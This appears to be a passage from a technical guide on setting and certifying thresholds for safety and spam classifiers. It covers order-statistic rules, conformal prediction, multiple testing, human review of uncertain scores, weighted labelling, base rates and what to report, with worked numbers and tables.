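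### Twenty safe and twenty unsafe items

With the typical sample from the earlier bell curves, which has 20 items per group and a gap from 1.87 to 3.13, the developer can't certify a 5% limit on false positives. Even with the threshold at the highest safe score, the chance of exceeding that limit could be 0.95^20, or 36%.

Moving the threshold higher inside the gap doesn't help unless the developer assumes something about the scores. If 6% of safe traffic scored above the whole gap, every threshold in the gap would break the limit, but a sample of 20 safe items would include none of that traffic 29% of the time.

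The developer could label 39 more safe items and use the highest of the 59 scores as the threshold. There is a 39/59 (66%) chance that one of the new items will have the highest score, so the threshold will probably rise. To certify a 5% limit on misses as well, with a 5% overall risk of failure, the developer would need 72 safe and 72 unsafe items, and all the safe items would still have to score below all the unsafe ones.

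The developer could also accept a looser limit, which is 14% for false positives alone or 17% for both errors together under the earlier bounds.

A third option is to have people review the messages that score inside the gap, while the classifier passes everything up to 1.87 and flags everything above 3.13. For these bell curves, about 3% of safe messages and 3% of unsafe ones would go to a reviewer, and the classifier would misclassify 0.09% of each group on its own. This doesn't guarantee that the 5% limit holds either, because the classifier would still flag any hard safe items that score above the gap. If wrongly blocking a message is the main worry, reviewers should check everything above 1.87 before the system blocks it.

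### Three hundred safe items

With 300 safe calibration items, a 5% limit and a 5% risk of failure, the rule gives k = 292, so the threshold is the ninth-highest safe score, with eight safe items above it. The chance of breaking the limit is then 3.4%. Allowing a ninth item above the threshold would raise that chance to 6.5%, which exceeds the 5% risk allowed.

Only 2.7% of the calibration items score above this threshold, although the limit is 5%. The difference is the margin for sampling error, and it shrinks as the calibration set grows. The table shows how this margin increases the share of unsafe items missed for the bell curves that Tong and colleagues simulated. The ideal threshold for those curves, with a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, misses 36% of unsafe items.

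| Safe calibration items | Safe items above the threshold | Average true false-positive rate | Average miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 1.7% | about 61% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | about 56% |
| 300 | 8 | 3.0% | about 46% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | about 41% |

So using more safe items to set the threshold improves detection, even though the classifier hasn't changed. Having few safe items reduces detection much less when the classifier is better. If the mean safe and unsafe scores are 5 standard deviations apart instead of 2, the threshold from 300 safe items misses only about 0.1% of unsafe items.

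The same 300 items are also just enough to certify a 1% limit. The threshold must then be the highest score of any safe item, so a single mislabelled item could push it far too high.

Suppose that on the test set, the classifier flags 9 of 300 new safe items and misses 2 of 100 unsafe ones. The false-positive rate is 3.0%, with an exact 95% interval from 1.4% to 5.6%, and the miss rate is 2.0%, with an interval from 0.2% to 7.0%. The false-positive interval extends above 5%, but this doesn't contradict the calibration result, because the test is a separate and fairly imprecise check. It is most useful for catching mistakes such as a calibration set from the wrong source.

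### Thresholds that hold on average

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that compare a new item's rank with those of calibration items. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to classifiers that look for phishing and spam. For each new email they calculate

p = (1 + number of safe calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

and flag the email if p is at most α. Since a new safe item is equally likely to take any rank, the probability of flagging it is at most α.

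With 300 safe items and α = 5%, this puts the threshold at the fifteenth-highest safe score. The false-positive rate, averaged over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, is 15/301, or just under 5%. But the developer has only one calibration set, and there is a 46% chance that its threshold has a true false-positive rate above 5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the variance of the true rate across calibration sets of n items as about α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For 300 items, the standard deviation is 1.25 percentage points.

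The difference between meeting a limit on average and meeting it with a particular threshold matters most in small samples. With 20 safe items, the conformal threshold for a 5% limit is the highest safe score. On average, 4.8% of new safe items score above this threshold, which meets the limit. But any one sample of 20 has a 36% chance of giving a threshold that more than 5% of new safe items exceed.

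Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* that controlling the error rate only on average is too weak when one kind of error does much more harm than the other, as in screening for toxic chemicals. That seems right for a developer who sets a threshold once and keeps it for a year. Someone who recalibrates every week might reasonably prefer the conformal threshold, because it detects more and its false alarm rate will average out over the weeks.

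Bista and colleagues used 2,000 legitimate emails to calibrate three classifiers to a 1% limit, and compared the results with thresholds tuned on a validation set.

| Classifier | False-positive rate, tuned | False-positive rate, conformal | Detection, tuned | Detection, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

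The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, so sampling error can hardly explain the 4.0% for Claude. Tied scores are a more likely cause. Claude gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, so moving the threshold by one step can move several per cent of all legitimate emails across it.

Tied scores can make the conformal threshold and the order-statistic rule very strict, though both remain valid. GPT-4o had no available threshold with a false-positive rate close to 1%, and the next stricter one lost over a third of its detections. Averaging three randomly varying GPT-4o answers per email gave 105 different scores and a detection rate of 73.2%, with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised detection to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions depended on the random draw, so two identical emails could get different verdicts.

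### Testing a list of thresholds

Some developers want to choose a threshold by a further criterion, or to cap a quantity that doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a problem of testing many hypotheses. The developer lists candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data. For each candidate, the developer calculates the probability of seeing as few errors as it made on that data if its true error rate were just above α, and keeps the candidate only if that probability is small enough.

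The Bonferroni correction for 100 candidate thresholds divides δ by 100, like the earlier adjustment for trying ten probes. With 300 safe items and a 5% limit, a threshold then passes only if at most three safe items score above it, compared with eight under the order-statistic rule. This stricter test lets the developer choose any threshold that passes.

Fixed-sequence testing largely avoids this drawback. The developer tests thresholds one at a time, starting with the strictest, uses the full δ for each test, and stops at the first failure. This allows eight false positives, the same number as the order-statistic rule.

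Testing a longer list of candidates requires more calibration images. Gogulapati's study set a 5% limit on errors among the images the system accepted, and corrected for 315 combinations of score, threshold and calibration size. With that correction, even a rule with no errors would need 171 accepted calibration images to qualify, up from 59 without it. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scoring methods had no threshold that qualified.

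Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can go down as well as up when the threshold rises, so ordinary fixed-sequence testing doesn't suit it. *Split Fixed Sequence Testing for Precision Control under Multiple Testing*, a worked example for the Python library MAPIE, uses part of the calibration data to find a good testing order and the rest to run the tests. The target was 80% precision on simulated data. A threshold chosen without any correction had 80.7% precision on the calibration set but only 76.9% on the test set. The split method had 85.1% on the calibration set and 81.5% on the test set, and the stricter Bonferroni correction had 88.6% and 85.6%.

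Another approach limits the error at every possible threshold at once. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, describe it as a way to set a threshold for detectors trained only on safe data, though they didn't use it in their experiments. It relies on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

true false-positive rate ≤ q + √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

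where q is the share of safe calibration items that the developer allows above the threshold. For 300 items and δ = 5%, the square root is 7.8 percentage points, so no threshold can meet a 5% limit. That would take at least 738 items, and a 1% limit would take 18,445. The advantage is that the developer can change the threshold later without a new calculation.

The table applies the methods to 300 safe items and a 5% limit.

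| Method | Safe items allowed above the threshold | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Sample rate of 5% or less | 15 | 57% |
| Conformal | 14 | 46% |
| Order-statistic rule | 8 | 3.4% |
| Bonferroni, 100 thresholds | 3 | at most 0.02% |
| Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz | no threshold qualifies | – |

### Assuming a shape for the scores

A developer who assumes that safe scores follow a normal distribution needs far fewer items. For 20 safe items, a 5% limit and a 5% risk of failure, standard tables give a threshold of the sample mean plus 2.40 sample standard deviations. In the 20-and-20 example, this threshold is usually about 2.4, well inside the gap. But it still breaks the limit if 6% of safe traffic scores above the gap.

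Assumptions about how the data are distributed are most tempting when items are scarce. Tong, Xia and colleagues (*Neyman-Pearson classification*, 2018) mention a lung cancer dataset with only 31 cases of the type that matters most, while the order-statistic rule needs 59 for calibration alone. Their alternative has no minimum sample size, but it assumes that both groups' features follow bell curves with the same spread.

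Wang, Xia and colleagues later developed a version that uses every item for both training and setting the threshold. They tested it on simulated data with 50 items per class, a 5% limit on the error rate in the capped class, and a 10% risk of exceeding that limit. The order-statistic rule needed 45 of the 50 items in the capped class to set the threshold, which left five for training, and it misclassified 61% of the other class on average. The new method misclassified 45%, and its average error rate in the capped class was 3.1%. The simulated data matched the new method's assumptions exactly, but the method also controlled errors better than its competitors on a spam email dataset whose features were far from bell-shaped.

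Fitted curves can do worse when scores are skewed, as in the earlier medical simulations. Modeling only the highest safe scores still requires assuming that rarer items follow the same trend.

*Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012) fits smooth curves to the scores of labelled and unlabelled items together, which allows estimates from very few labels. Model-based estimates can be biased, however, because they make strong assumptions about how scores and labels are distributed (*Needle in a Haystack*, 2020).

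Bayesian estimates make explicit what is assumed about the false-positive rate before testing. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance flags none of 20 safe items. If every false-positive rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the true rate is above 5% is now 34%. Earlier evidence equivalent to another 40 safe items with no false positives would reduce this to 4.4%. Including this evidence could be reasonable if it came from the same classifier on similar traffic, but most of the confidence would then come from the earlier evidence.

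### Capping both errors

A single threshold can't always keep both error rates low. In the simulation by Tong, Feng and Li, a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of safe items, but missing only 5% of unsafe items requires a threshold of 0.355. The solution is to use both thresholds, so that the classifier passes items scoring up to 0.355, flags items scoring above 1.645 and sends the rest to people, who would have to review 31% of the safe items and 31% of the unsafe ones.

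Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, study how to send as few items as possible to review while keeping both errors within their limits. They prove that the excess over the ideal amount of review shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, and that no method can do better in the worst case. Halving the excess therefore takes about four times as many labelled items.

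With a better classifier, the threshold for false positives falls below the one for misses. If the means are 0 and 5, the two thresholds are 1.645 and 3.355. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) calls the range between them a null region, because it belongs to neither group, and notes that it can appear when the groups are well separated. Any threshold in this range meets both limits, so nothing needs review. The range resembles a gap but is a property of the population, so the developer has to estimate its edges. One way is to apply the order-statistic rule to each group separately, using δ/2 each time.

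### Which items to label

Random sampling works well for collecting safe items because nearly all traffic is safe, but it yields few unsafe ones. If one message in 1,000 is unsafe, a developer would have to label about 59,000 random messages to find 59 unsafe examples.

Scoring messages takes little compute, so the developer can use the scores to decide which messages to label. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the developer labels 500 messages from each of three score ranges in a log of 100,000 messages.

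| Score | Messages in the log | Labelled | Unsafe among those labelled | Estimated unsafe in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.2 | 96,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3,000 | 500 | 10 | 60 |
| Above 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 400 | 800 |

The classifier missed 10 of the 410 messages labelled unsafe, or 2.4%. But each label in the middle range represents six messages, and each label in the top range represents only two. Weighting each label by the number of messages it represents gives 60 misses out of 860, or 7.0%.

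The estimate still depends heavily on the lowest range. Finding no unsafe messages among 500 is consistent with a rate of up to 0.6%, which would mean about 570 more misses and a miss rate of 44%. A single unsafe message in that sample would have counted as 192 and raised the estimate to 24%. *Agile Modeling* (2023), a study of image classifiers, didn't use weights, partly because they become so large in ranges like this. That may be acceptable for comparing classifiers, but without weights the sample doesn't give the error rate in real traffic.

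*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a bad classifier can make a weighted estimate less precise but can't bias it, because people still decide the labels. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) uses weighted samples to choose thresholds for a target detection rate or precision. The order-statistic rule, however, needs a plain random sample of safe items because it counts each item equally.

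How much labelling this saves depends on the scores. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) divided items into groups and, within each group, favoured those the classifier seemed likely to get wrong. With 100 labels on a dataset of handwritten digits, the average squared error of their estimate was about a ninth of that from random sampling. With 500 labels on a credit dataset, it was only about 30% lower. On another set of digits, the method worked better when it favoured likely errors without dividing the items into groups.

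Related messages also provide less information than independent ones here. If 300 safe messages come from 30 users and each user's messages always pass or fail together, the developer can only certify a false-alarm rate of at most 9.5%, with a 5% risk that the limit fails. The developer can safely use one random message per user and treat the number of users as the sample size. Alternatively, the developer can use the highest score in each conversation, and the limit then applies to the share of safe conversations with at least one false alarm.

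### When unsafe messages are rare

A low false-positive rate can still mean that most flags are wrong. If π is the share of traffic that is unsafe, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are correct = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The table assumes 100,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe, and a detection rate of 95%.

| False-positive rate | Unsafe messages flagged | Safe messages flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
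|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

On a test set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, 95% of flags would be correct even in the first row. In the email study by Bista and colleagues, 99.4% of the BERT classifier's flags were correct when about half the emails were malicious. With the same threshold, 77.6% were correct when 2% of the emails were malicious. A threshold chosen for its precision, as in the MAPIE example, therefore keeps that precision only if the calibration set has the same share of unsafe items as real traffic.

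Before collecting any items, the developer should work out α from the number of false alarms that reviewers or users can tolerate. In this example, if about half of all flags must be correct, α is 0.1%, and certifying that limit takes at least 2,995 safe items.

### What to report

A published threshold is easier to judge if the developer reports:

- the exact version of the classifier, the threshold and whether a score equal to it counts as flagged
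- where the calibration and test items came from, when, how the developer selected and labelled them, and how many independent users, conversations or templates they represent
- which error the developer capped, the limit α, the risk of failure δ and the rule for choosing the threshold
- how many classifiers and thresholds the developer tried on the calibration items
- the number of errors and items in each test group, with exact intervals for both error rates
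- the expected share of correct flags, and the share of unsafe traffic it assumes

Gogulapati also distinguishes the target (5% for one scoring method) from the upper bound from calibration (4.03%) and the error rate observed in the test (2.05%). Only the upper bound is evidence that the rule met its target with the stated confidence. If no threshold qualified, the study recorded "not certified" and left the error rate undefined instead of entering zero.

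For the 300-item example, a developer could write: "We set the threshold at the 292nd of 300 safe scores, from 300 different users in October. If traffic stays the same, there is at most a 5% chance that the threshold flags more than 5% of safe messages. In a separate test, it flagged 9 of 300 safe messages (95% interval 1.4% to 5.6%) and missed 2 of 100 unsafe ones (0.2% to 7.0%). If one message in 1,000 is unsafe, we expect about 3% of flags to be correct."
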